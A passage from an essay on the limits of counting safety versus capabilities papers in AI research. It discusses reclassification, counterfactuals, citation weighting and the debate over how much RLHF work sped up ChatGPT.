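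The 2017 preferences paper could be such a case. Riedel and Deibel labelled it safety research, so a count of capabilities papers doesn't reflect any contribution it made to ChatGPT. Reclassifying it as capabilities research would hardly help. Reclassifying one of the project's 26 safety papers from 2020 would lower the safety share only from 0.71% to 0.68%, even if that paper had done more to speed up AI than all the others together.

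Counts also don't account for what would have happened anyway, so three groups that publish much the same method add three papers to the total. And if a company trains a far more capable model but keeps the method secret, neither count changes, so the ratio of safety papers to capabilities papers can improve while the balance between safety and capabilities gets worse.

In ETO's first count, the average safety article had 33 citations and the average AI article had 16, so weighting papers by citations would roughly double the safety share, to about 4%. Weighting would not solve the problem of unequal effects, though, because a citation does not show whether the later work served safety or capabilities.

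Estimating the papers' effects would require the kind of argument that Christiano and Habryka had about RLHF for each important paper. Even their estimates of how much sooner ChatGPT would bring advanced AI ranged from one to sixteen weeks.
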